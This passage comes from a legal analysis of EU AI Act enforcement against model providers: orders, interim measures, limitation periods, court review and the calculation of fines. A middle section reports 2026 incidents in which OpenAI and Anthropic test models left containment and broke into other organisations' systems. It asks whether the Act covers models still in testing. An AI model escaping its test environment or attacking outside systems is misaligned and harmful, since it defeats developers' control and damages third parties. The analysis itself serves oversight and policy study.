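- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, the training summary and the appointment of an EU representative;
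- reduce a systemic risk, if a model evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it at EU level;
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers what customers already have. The difference hardly matters for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can switch off access for everyone. If anyone can download the model's weights, however, the developer can take down the download page but cannot recover the copies people already have.

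Article 93 lets the Commission order providers to meet certain obligations, but its list omits Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If a provider fails to report serious incidents, the Commission can fine it but has no express power under Article 93 to order it to start reporting. The Commission could order the provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation of the model, which is a roundabout way to deal with missing reports. It could also restrict the model's supply, but that would often be disproportionate. The omission may be a drafting mistake, but the Omnibus left it in place.

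A provider that faces an order has fewer procedural rights than one that faces a fine. The Commission does not have to open proceedings or issue preliminary findings before it makes an order. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the provision that applies Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation to these providers. Under Article 18, an authority must give exact reasons for its decision and normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond before it decides. In an emergency, it can act first and hear the company afterwards.

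### Interim measures

The Implementing Regulation also allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it has proved an infringement. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence must point to an infringement at first sight (a prima facie finding).

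Commenters on the draft regulation disagreed about this power in April 2026. CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, wanted the Commission to delete it. It argued that the AI Act and the market surveillance regulation provide for such measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot add powers to the law it implements. It also warned that stopping a model would disrupt the many products built on it. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supported the power on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He wanted the regulation to confirm that the power covers models already on the market.

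CCIA Europe's legal argument has some force because the provisions on which the Commission based the regulation, Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, don't mention interim measures. They let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to have a model restricted or withdrawn, so an interim measure only lets it use that power earlier. The first provider to receive such an order would probably ask the EU courts to settle the question. The association's other complaint, that providers would have no right to be heard, is weaker because Article 94 gives them that right, if necessary after the measure is imposed.

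Interim measures are available only before the Commission opens proceedings. Uuk called this an arbitrary constraint, since complex investigations take time and a serious risk may emerge halfway through. The final text kept it. Once proceedings are open, the Commission has to rely on Article 93, so it has a reason to delay opening them if it expects an emergency.

### Proceedings that can end in a fine

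The Commission can use all its investigative powers before it opens proceedings, so the opening may come late in a case, when it already has most of the evidence. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently done any of the following:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
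- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- refused access to a model for an evaluation.

Before it decides on a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission can set a longer period or extend it on request, and it does not have to consider anything that arrives late. The draft had set the minimum at 14 days, as CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) noted. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases, in line with competition law.

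The reply may not exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or 235,000 characters in total (very roughly 40,000 words). Annexes don't count if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length. A provider can therefore attach its test results, but it can't continue its argument in an annex. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to waive the limit in complex technical cases, but the final regulation doesn't allow this. It also doesn't provide for an oral hearing, which companies can request in competition cases.

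Once the provider has received the preliminary findings, it can ask for access to the Commission's file to prepare its defence. The provider itself gets the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. The full file normally goes only to outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has named to the Commission in advance. These advisers may not tell the provider what the confidential documents contain. If one of them takes a job with the provider or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, the adviser and the provider must inform the Commission.

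These restrictions exist because the file on one developer may contain other companies' secrets. Suppose a start-up complains that a developer's documentation is wrong and supports its complaint with its own source code. An outside expert advising the developer can examine the code, but the developer's engineers can't, even though they may be best able to explain what went wrong. If the advisers think their client needs to see a document, they have one week to ask the Commission for a version without the secrets. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from the advisers. Neither the advisers nor the developer can see the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with the AI Board, the scientific panel and national authorities.

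Uuk recommended that the regulation expressly treat a complainant's identity as confidential, to protect start-ups like this one from retaliation. The final text protects business secrets and "other confidential information" but does not mention complainants' identities, so a start-up would have to persuade the Commission that its name counts as "other confidential information".

Providers can probably also withhold some legal advice from the Commission. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* says that in competition cases the Commission may not collect a company's correspondence with external lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area. The Court of Justice recognised this protection in the AM & S case in 1982. The firm thinks it probably applies under the AI Act too, because it rests on fundamental rights. Many frontier developers get much of their legal advice from American lawyers, and the rule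 would not protect that advice.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by decision. It can reopen them if, for instance, the provider supplied misleading information, the measures it took did not work, or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. The regulation introduces its list of grounds with the word "including", so the Commission may be able to rely on others. CCIA Europe wanted reopening to depend on significant new evidence.

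### Time limits in an invented case

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing infringement, the period starts on the day the infringement ends. Any step the Commission takes in its investigation, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five-year period.

Imagine a developer called Orvane, based in Canada, that releases a model with systemic risk without properly testing its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

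| Date | Event | A fine is possible until |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | Orvane releases the model | Period has not started |
| 12 January 2027 | The Commission requests information | Period has not started |
| 3 May 2027 | The Commission demands access and evaluates the model | Period has not started |
| 6 September 2027 | The Commission invites Orvane to a structured dialogue but finds its proposed commitments too weak | Period has not started |
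| 8 November 2027 | The Commission requests measures to reduce the risk | Period has not started |
| 1 December 2027 | Orvane completes the tests and adds safeguards, which ends the infringement | December 2032 |
| 7 February 2028 | The Commission opens proceedings | February 2033 |
| 2 October 2028 | The Commission sends its preliminary findings | October 2033 |
| 23 October 2028 | Earliest possible deadline for Orvane's reply | October 2033 |
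| 15 May 2029 | The Commission fines Orvane | |

Orvane's infringement lasted 15 months, and fixing the model did not protect the company from a fine. The Commission needed the evaluation before it could request measures to reduce the systemic risk. If it had instead accepted Orvane's commitments in September 2027, the case could have ended then.

The Commission cannot extend the period indefinitely by sending one request after another. The outer limit is twice the normal period, or ten years, so it would have to impose any fine on Orvane by December 2037. Only court proceedings against its decision can extend that limit. CCIA Europe argued that each step the Commission takes should only pause the clock, and that the regulation should list every step that counts. Uuk considered the rules appropriate and consistent with other EU laws. But by 2037 Orvane would probably have replaced the model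 many times, and the people who tested it might be hard to find.

Once a decision to fine becomes final, the Commission has five years to enforce payment. Steps to collect the money restart that period, and the regulation sets no limit on its total length.

### Review by the EU courts

Orvane would have two months and ten days to challenge the fine before the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts. Either side could then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

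Article 101 gives the EU courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can replace the Commission's assessment of the amount with their own and cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company that sues could therefore end up paying more, although the courts have rarely increased fines in competition cases.

Courts have less freedom when they review an order to restrict or withdraw a model than when they review a fine. They can annul an unlawful order but can't replace it with a milder one. The order also stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. To get a suspension, the company must show, among other things, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. A fine can be repaid with interest, but a company may gain little from winning back the right to sell a model that is by then two years old. The request for suspension could therefore matter more than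 the final judgment.

A company can sometimes go to court before an investigation ends. Orrick mentions a social media company that challenged a request for information in a competition case. A developer could probably also challenge a decision that demands its model weights.

The limitation period stops while a decision is before the courts. If Orvane sued in July 2029 and the General Court annulled the fine in July 2032 because the Commission had wrongly withheld documents, the outer limit would move three years, to December 2040. The Commission could then correct its mistake and adopt a new decision.

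### Stronger powers over AI systems

Everything described so far concerns models. The Omnibus added Articles 75a to 75d, which give the Office separate and stronger powers over the AI systems it supervises, such as ChatGPT.

The biggest difference is the power to inspect. Under *Article 75a* (Future of Life Institute), officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, question staff and seal rooms during the inspection. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a court's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether it is necessary or demand the Office's case file. Officials can't enter premises outside the EU, but the Office can inspect remotely and order a company to preserve documents.

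The Office may use information from an inspection only for the purposes of the AI Act. The Act includes the rules for models, so the Office could probably use a document from an inspection about ChatGPT to start a case about the underlying model, even though the inspection itself must concern ChatGPT.

| | General-purpose AI models | AI systems supervised by the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | No | Yes, at premises in the EU |
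| Binding commitments | Only to reduce systemic risk | For any relevant duty under the Act |
| Fines for breaking commitments | Not expressly | Yes |
| Periodic penalty payments | Mentioned, but with no grounds or maximum | Yes |
| Recovery of supervision costs | No express power | Yes, in cases of non-compliance |
| Publication of decisions | No express duty | Required for commitments and non-compliance, with the company's name |

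Commitments about systems are also more useful to both sides. Under *Article 75b*, an operator can offer them to secure compliance with any relevant provision, not only to reduce a systemic risk. If the Office rejects them as inadequate, it must explain why when it concludes the case.

### Periodic penalty payments

A company has little reason to obey an order quickly if it can earn more by ignoring it than it would lose through a one-off fine. Periodic penalty payments address this by adding a sum for each day of delay. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c*, the Office can use them to make a company submit to an investigation or inspection, answer a formal request for information, give correct explanations during an inspection, take corrective action, keep its binding commitments or comply with a decision that it has broken the Act.

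The rule setting the maximum daily penalty is badly worded. For each day of delay, the Office can demand up to 5% of a company's "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" in the previous financial year. If "average daily" applies to turnover as well as income, a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion has an average daily turnover of about €27.4 million. It could then owe up to about €1.4 million a day, or roughly €41 million after 30 days.

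However, the phrase could also be read literally to mean 5% of annual turnover for each day. The same company would then owe up to €500 million a day, and its entire annual turnover after 20 days. The legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, since the same paragraph requires the payments to be proportionate. The daily-average reading also matches the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition-style law for the largest platforms, which refers to average daily worldwide turnover. The wording in Article 75c seems to come from the Digital Services Act, which contains the same ambiguity.

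"Income" is unclear too. If it meant profit, and the Office had to use income instead of turnover, a developer losing money would owe nothing. The article does not explain how to choose between income and turnover.

It is doubtful whether the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments on model providers. Article 101 refers to "the fine or periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount, and the Implementing Regulation mentions such payments in its rules on time limits. But the operative part of Article 101 empowers the Commission only to impose fines. Neither text sets out when the Commission could impose a periodic payment on a model provider, what procedure it would follow or what the maximum would be.

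Lawyers have paid little attention to this gap. The notes on the Commission's powers by Wilson Sonsini, CMS and Orrick discuss fines but not periodic payments. Uuk raised the problem in April 2026. He took the references as a sign that the payments were available, but contrasted the lack of detail with the express provisions in the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. He asked the Commission to fill the gap in the Implementing Regulation, but the final version, adopted in July, did not.

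The Commission may have had little choice, because a penalty needs a clear basis in law, and an implementing regulation can specify how a power works but probably can't create one. The legislators could have amended Article 101 in the Omnibus, but they wrote detailed rules on periodic payments for AI systems and left the article on models unchanged. A court would therefore have good reason to treat the stray reference in Article 101 as a drafting leftover, not as a power to penalise model providers by the day.

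If Orvane had refused to let the Commission evaluate its model, the Commission could have fined it for the refusal, but only after issuing preliminary findings and giving Orvane at least 21 days to reply. No daily penalty would have built up in the meantime, though the Commission could have taken the length of the refusal into account when setting the fine. If Orvane had then ignored a new demand for access, the Commission could have fined it again, but it would have had to follow the same procedure each time.

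## Whether the Act reaches models still in testing: the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' computer systems. These incidents may lead to the Commission's first formal cases against model providers, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model its developer has not yet released.

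Two OpenAI models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that three versions of Claude had entered the systems of three organisations it did not name, according to Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice*. Anthropic denies that Claude escaped or tried to, and says a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, gave the models internet access.

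### The Commission's response

Both companies told the Commission about the incidents privately before the incidents became public. At the end of July officials said they would consider whether a more formal procedure was necessary. The Commission sent its general requests for information in August. On 9 October Virkkunen met the scientific panel and spoke of similar losses of control at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, as Punto Informatico reports. The experts told her that many incidents might be going unreported.

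On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the Commission was looking into the two companies. Constantin (2026), relaying the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and had sent them requests for information.

Accounts differ on when the Office first asked specifically about the incidents. Euronews and Bloomberg both describe requests about them in October. But in a speech in Dublin that month, Virkkunen listed the subjects as security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same as in the August requests. In Lisbon in November, she told ECO that the Office had first sent the two companies more general questions, then specific ones about the incidents on Friday 6 November. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI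 et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) counts two requests to each company, which fits either account, and dates the companies' replies to 24 November. The Office also wanted to know which models were involved.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was still the position on 6 December. By then, the Commission had not announced any proceedings or found that either company had broken the Act.

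### The argument that testing is exempt

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before they reach the market or enter service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) similarly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that model providers' duties should apply once a model is on the market.

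Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks the legislators never foresaw agents escaping during tests. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters argues that the OpenAI incident probably falls outside the duty to report serious incidents, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal.

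Four members of the European Parliament agree. In September they complained that the Act covers neither research and development nor testing, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026). One of them, Brando Benifei, was a main architect of the law. His opinion carries political weight, but courts interpret the adopted text rather than a legislator's comments on it two years later. The four were also campaigning to close what they called legislative gaps, so they had a reason to emphasise them.

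The exclusion ends when the model reaches the market, so it does not cover tests that a company runs on a model it already sells in the EU. Under Article 2(8), it also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses this term for planned, temporary trials of an AI system outside a laboratory, so a laboratory test probably doesn't qualify, even if the agent accidentally attacks a real company.

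### The argument that the duties begin earlier

The Commission's best textual argument is Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would add little if nothing a company did before release could breach the Act. Even then, it could cover training that continues after release, and it could oblige a provider to assess at launch any risks that arose from how it built the model.

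A complete exemption for models still in testing is harder to reconcile with the duty to notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate a model's total training computation before the main training run starts, so that they can notify as soon as they expect it to pass the threshold for systemic risk. At least one duty can therefore arise before the main training run. OpenAI or Anthropic could answer that legislators wrote this specific exception into Article 52 to get early warning, and that it proves nothing about Article 55.

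The Commission makes its broadest claim in the same guidelines, where it treats a model's life cycle as beginning with the "large pre-training run", the main stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities. It includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the life cycle. The Commission published this a year before the incidents, so the interpretation cannot have been a response to them, and OpenAI and Anthropic had time to prepare.

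But the guidelines do not bind providers, and they acknowledge that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The phrase "entire model lifecycle" comes from the recitals, which can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. The guidelines also do not explain how a company can owe continuous duties as the provider of a model it has not released and may never release.

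The Code of Practice follows the life-cycle approach too. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal study for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that signatories promise to assess a model's risks during development and to continue only if they judge those risks acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. A voluntary code can't extend the scope of a law, and the Commission can fine a signatory only for breaching the Act. Still, after making that promise, either company would find it awkward to argue that it couldn't be expected to assess the risks of its tests.

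### The argument from escape

Commission officials have also made a narrower argument. One told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official cited Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. Regnier, the Commission spokesman, similarly told the news agency AFP that the Act can apply from the testing phase if a loss of control has consequences for the EU's internal market, for instance through a cyberattack.

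Article 2(8) contains no provision ending the exclusion when a model escapes. Under Article 3, placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI did not supply a model to Hugging Face when its agents broke in. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as having been put into service. The Commission could reply that an attack on another company is no longer a "testing activity", whatever the developer intended. This might take the attack outside the exclusion, but the Commission would still need to show that the Act imposed a duty on the developer of an unreleased model.

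The argument also has a timing problem. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission may treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would have happened before the models escaped. If the Act did not apply at that point, the developer had no duty to breach, and the escape could not create one retroactively. At most, the developer might have had to report the incident and limit the damage from then on.

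The Commission can avoid this contradiction by arguing that the duty exists throughout development but that it chooses to enforce it only when something goes wrong in the EU. The escape would then affect the Commission's enforcement priorities but not the scope of the law. However, that position relies entirely on Article 55 and the life-cycle argument. According to Euronews, the Commission compares the incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory. That comparison also fits the life-cycle argument better, because biosafety rules apply to a laboratory before anything escapes.

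Anthropic has a further defence because it says Claude never escaped. If so, the anonymous official's criterion would not cover its case. Regnier's phrase, "loss of control", is wider and could include a test that a company wrongly believed was closed.

Even if the Act covered the tests, the companies might not be fined. The duties had applied since August 2025, but both companies disclosed the break-ins before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026. They could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct that had ended by then. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that an infringement continued, for example because a company's risk assessment remained inadequate in the autumn. This may be one reason the Office asked what the companies had changed since the incidents.

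### Models already on sale

The Commission's position is strongest where a company was testing a model that it already supplied in the EU. The exclusion no longer applies to such a model, and Article 55 covers the risks of its use. One of the three Claude versions was Mythos 5, which Anthropic had made available to a limited number of partners. Supplying a model to a few selected customers, even for free, can count as placing it on the market. But the supply has to be on the EU market, and the first organisations with access to Mythos were mostly American. The answer for Mythos 5 may therefore depend on whether Anthropic had supplied it to anyone in the EU before the tests.

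If it had, the Commission would still have to prove a breach. An accident alone does not show that a company assessed its risks badly. Anthropic could blame the misunderstanding with Irregular, but hiring a contractor to run tests does not transfer the provider's duties under Article 55, and negligence is enough for a fine. The Commission could therefore have an easier legal case against Anthropic than against OpenAI, even though Anthropic's incident was less dramatic and no model broke out of containment.

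### Unreleased versions

Companies that sell one model are usually testing the next. Under the Commission's guidelines, whether the Act covers the model in testing depends on how the two are related. Suppose Orvane, the invented developer from the previous section, sells a model in the EU and trains a copy of it further to make it better at finding software vulnerabilities. Both versions come from the same pre-training run, so the Commission would regard them as one model, which is already on the market. Orvane would have to assess the new version's risks before testing it.

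Orvane could object that EU product law normally depends on whether each individual product has reached the market, not whether a similar one has. The Commission's *Blue Guide* on product rules, to which the guidelines refer, takes this approach. It works well for products such as toasters but is harder to apply to a model that its developer may update every few weeks. If every update counted as a new product, the exclusion would apply again each time.

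If Orvane instead started a new pre-training run, it would have a new model, and the case for exclusion would be much stronger. Under the guidelines, the new model's life cycle would have begun, but Orvane would not yet have placed it on the market, and selling an older model does not obviously make Orvane the provider of the new one. OpenAI's case may depend on whether the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face shared a pre-training run with a model already on sale in the EU. If it did, the Commission can use its life-cycle argument in full. If it did not, the Commission would have to persuade a court that duties apply to a model that has never been on the market in any form.

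Releasing the new model would largely settle whether the Act applies from then on. Under Recital 97, the exception for research does not affect the duty to comply once a model reaches the market. The Office could then ask for the test results, examine how the company responded to an earlier escape and fine the company if it ignored that escape in its risk assessment at launch.

### Models used only inside the company

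A company might never sell its strongest model, and instead use it internally to write code, look for security flaws or help train its successors. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Act has no equivalent provision, and Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act applies to internal use.

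According to the guidelines, a company places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that screens job applicants at a developer's Dublin office would meet the second condition. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot might meet the first, depending on what "essential" means. The company would probably argue that the model was not essential if programmers could have done the same work.

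Pistillo proposes another way the Act could apply. Under Recital 97, a model counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its engineers in Paris a coding agent could therefore bring the underlying model under the Act. Pistillo reads the exclusion in Article 2(8) as covering training and testing before any deployment, internal or external, and ending when staff start using the model for their work.

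This argument is plausible, but it relies on a recital to extend the term "placing on the market" well beyond its ordinary meaning. Under the same recital, the duties should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect anyone's rights, which seems to exempt much of the internal use that concerns Pistillo. The argument also requires use in the EU. If only the staff in San Francisco had access to the agent, it would be hard to say the company had put it into service "in the Union". Pistillo accepts that the meaning of these words is unclear.

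Article 2(6) separately exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Experts dispute whether this covers AI that helps build better AI. Pistillo argues that it mostly doesn't, because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. He borrows a test from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which regulates small, controlled experiments more lightly than product development. Under that test, a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception would be exempt, but an agent that speeds up the training of the company's next commercial model would not.

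The analogy may not convince a court. REACH defines scientific research partly by weight (less than one tonne of a substance a year), which has no obvious counterpart for software. Pistillo also mentions a recital in the EU's data protection law that defines scientific research broadly, including privately funded technological development, and a developer would cite that instead. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, a summary of a 2026 paper on these exemptions, likewise says the words "sole purpose" create uncertainty and potential loopholes.

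### Supervision when the strongest models are not public

The choice between these readings determines when the AI Office can first demand anything from a developer.

| Model | If the exclusion lasts until release | If duties follow the life cycle | If an escape triggers the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| On sale in the EU | Duties apply, including during later tests | Duties apply, including during later tests | No escape needed |
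| Unreleased, from a company that sells other models | Only early notification until release | Duties apply from the main training run | Duties apply after an escape that affects the EU |
| Used only inside the company | No duties, unless the internal use counts as placing on the market | Uncertain, because the guidelines still require a link to the market | Duties apply after an escape that affects the EU |

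If the exclusion lasts until release, the Office will often supervise models that their developers have already surpassed. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Researchers generally assume that the best models at any time are internal. The Office could learn from a notification that such a model was coming, but it could not require a risk assessment or test the model itself. A developer that considered a model too dangerous to sell could keep using it internally with less supervision than a weaker model on the market would get.

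The life-cycle reading would mainly affect a handful of large developers, because the duties in Article 55 apply only to models with systemic risk, which cost a great deal to train. Universities and start-ups running small experiments would have little to fear from it. Supporters of a broad exclusion can still argue that research needs freedom and that a company should not have to consult Brussels before every experiment. But large developers' tests can harm people who never agreed to take part in them, as happened over the summer.

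The life-cycle reading would give the Office the most useful power, because the Office could ask, before an agent escapes, how a company isolates its test environments. It would also have the EU regulating experiments that an American company runs on American servers with a model it has not offered to anyone in Europe. Virkkunen described the law more narrowly in Dublin, saying that the duties apply to advanced models placed on the European market, according to ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026).

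An escape trigger would sit between the two, but whether it applied would depend heavily on luck. If the same containment failure let an agent attack a company with customers in France one day and a purely Australian one the next, only the first attack would bring in the AI Office, even though the developer's precautions were equally poor in both cases. The Office could also investigate and order changes only after the attack, too late to prevent it.

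Other laws apply in the meantime. Article 2(8) itself requires companies to follow applicable EU law in their research, including data protection rules. Those rules could matter if an agent broke into a company and copied personal data, but they do not require a developer to assess whether its next model might escape.

For now, much depends on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic informed the Commission, and Virkkunen maintains that companies must report such incidents. Küsters thinks there is no clear channel for reporting incidents in pre-release tests, and he wants the Commission to create one through the Code of Practice or new guidance. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. The Commission could issue guidance fairly quickly, but a company that disagreed could still cite Article 2(8) and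 refuse to report. Only a court ruling or an amendment to the Act would settle whether the company had to report.

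## How a fine on a model provider is calculated

The Commission can fine a model provider any sum up to the ceiling in Article 101. If T stands for the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, the ceiling is the higher of two amounts:

maximum fine = max(€15 million, 0.03 × T)

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, because 3% of €500 million is €15 million. The fixed sum applies to companies below that turnover and the percentage to companies above it.

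| Turnover in the preceding year | Maximum fine | Maximum fine as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| €5 million | €15 million | 300% |
| €100 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 3% |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | 3% |

The last row is close to the case of Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose ceiling Christoph puts at more than €9 billion.

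Turnover measures sales, so a developer that loses money has the same maximum fine as a profitable one with equal sales. Money from investors doesn't count as turnover. If a developer has raised billions but sells almost nothing, the Commission can fine it at most €15 million.

### One ceiling for every kind of conduct

The same ceiling covers all four grounds for a fine, from breaching the Act's rules on models to refusing access for an evaluation. Christoph reports a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for failures to provide information or access, but the official text of Article 101 on the European Commission's help site contains no such tier. A lower tier might lead a company to refuse an evaluation, since one with a turnover of €10 billion would face a fine of up to €100 million for refusing and up to €300 million for failing.

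*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) instead puts the maximum for model providers too high, at 7% or €35 million. Both mistakes probably come from Article 99, which sets the penalties for most other breaches of the Act, especially those concerning AI systems. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* lists the three penalty tiers in Article 99.

| Provision | Breach | Fixed sum | Share of turnover | The two meet at |
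|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 99 | Prohibited practices | €35 million | 7% | €500 million |
| Article 99 | Other listed duties | €15 million | 3% | €500 million |
| Article 99 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million | 1% | €750 million |
| Article 101 | All four grounds, for model providers | €15 million | 3% | €500 million |

As a percentage of turnover, the maximum fine for a model provider that lies to the Commission is therefore three times the maximum for a company that lies to a national authority about an AI system. For the most serious conduct, however, model providers face a lower maximum. An employer that uses a banned system to read its workers' emotions can be fined up to 7% of turnover, while a developer that releases a model without checking whether it helps people make biological weapons can be fined up to 3%.

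The Commission's original 2021 proposal set higher percentages for ordinary breaches. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), its tiers were 6% or €30 million for prohibited practices, 4% or €20 million for other obligations, and 2% or €10 million for misleading information. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added during negotiations.

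It is less clear whether the ceiling in Article 101 applies to each infringement or to all of them together. Suppose Orvane, the invented developer from earlier sections, has a ceiling of €300 million, fails to test its model properly and then gives the Commission misleading answers about the tests. Depending on the answer, the maximum total fine could be €300 million or €600 million. In competition law the limit applies per infringement, and the Commission will probably want to follow that practice. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, the total fine for linked operations may not exceed the maximum for the most serious infringement. Article 101 has no such rule, although the Commission would still have to keep the total proportionate.

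### No special rule for small companies

Under Article 99, the maximum fine for small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, is the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) describes proposals by the French and Czech presidencies of the Council, early in the negotiations, to limit one of the fines to 2% of turnover for small companies, instead of 4%.

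Article 99 sets a lower cap on fines for small companies, including start-ups, but Article 101 does not. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million that breaches an ordinary duty as the provider of an AI system can be fined up to €150,000 under Article 99. If the same start-up trains a general-purpose model and fails to publish a summary of its training data, it can be fined up to €15 million under Article 101, which is 100 times as much.

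The Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose AI models includes those trained with more than 10^23 operations, which is no longer expensive. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second needs about 70,000 hours, which costs about $140,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Small firms such as the French developer Pleias have signed the Code of Practice as model providers, although the legislators may have assumed that only large companies would train such models.

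A fine of three times annual turnover for a missing summary would almost certainly be disproportionate, and the EU courts could reduce it. So the high ceiling is unlikely to ruin many start-ups. Its main effect is that a small developer can't tell from the Act how far below €15 million a realistic fine would be.

### Companies that grow quickly

Article 101 refers to turnover "in the preceding financial year" without specifying what the year precedes. Competition law has almost the same wording, which the courts normally take to mean the last full financial year before the Commission's decision. On that reading, if the Commission fines Orvane in May 2029, the ceiling depends on Orvane's turnover in 2028, even though the infringement ended in December 2027.

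A growing company's ceiling therefore lags behind its current size. If Orvane's turnover was €10 billion in 2028 and has since risen to an annual rate of €30 billion, the €300 million ceiling is only 1% of its current turnover. But a long investigation raises such a company's ceiling, because each new financial year replaces one with lower turnover.

Anthropic is an extreme case. Fortune (2026) reports that the company told prospective investors its revenue was $787 million in the second quarter of 2025, $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $11.5 billion in the second. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, its annualised revenue rose from $4 billion in July 2025 to more than $9 billion by January 2026. These figures suggest that its 2025 turnover was between $4 billion and $5 billion, which would cap a fine imposed in 2026 at roughly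 $120 million to $150 million. That is about one day's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic averaged about $126 million a day ($11.5 billion over 91 days).

The ceiling will be much higher in 2027. Even if Anthropic's quarterly revenue stopped growing after June 2026, its 2026 turnover would be about $39 billion, which would put the ceiling at nearly $1.2 billion. The lower ceiling before 2027 is unlikely to matter, since the proceedings expected in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* could hardly lead to a fine before then.

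A company's turnover can also fall sharply before the decision, for example if a developer sells its models to a rival. In *Britannia Alloys*, a 2007 competition case, the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to use an earlier year for a company that had sold its business and had no turnover in the year before the decision. The Commission could try the same approach under the AI Act. If that failed, the fixed €15 million limit would still apply.

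### Whose turnover counts

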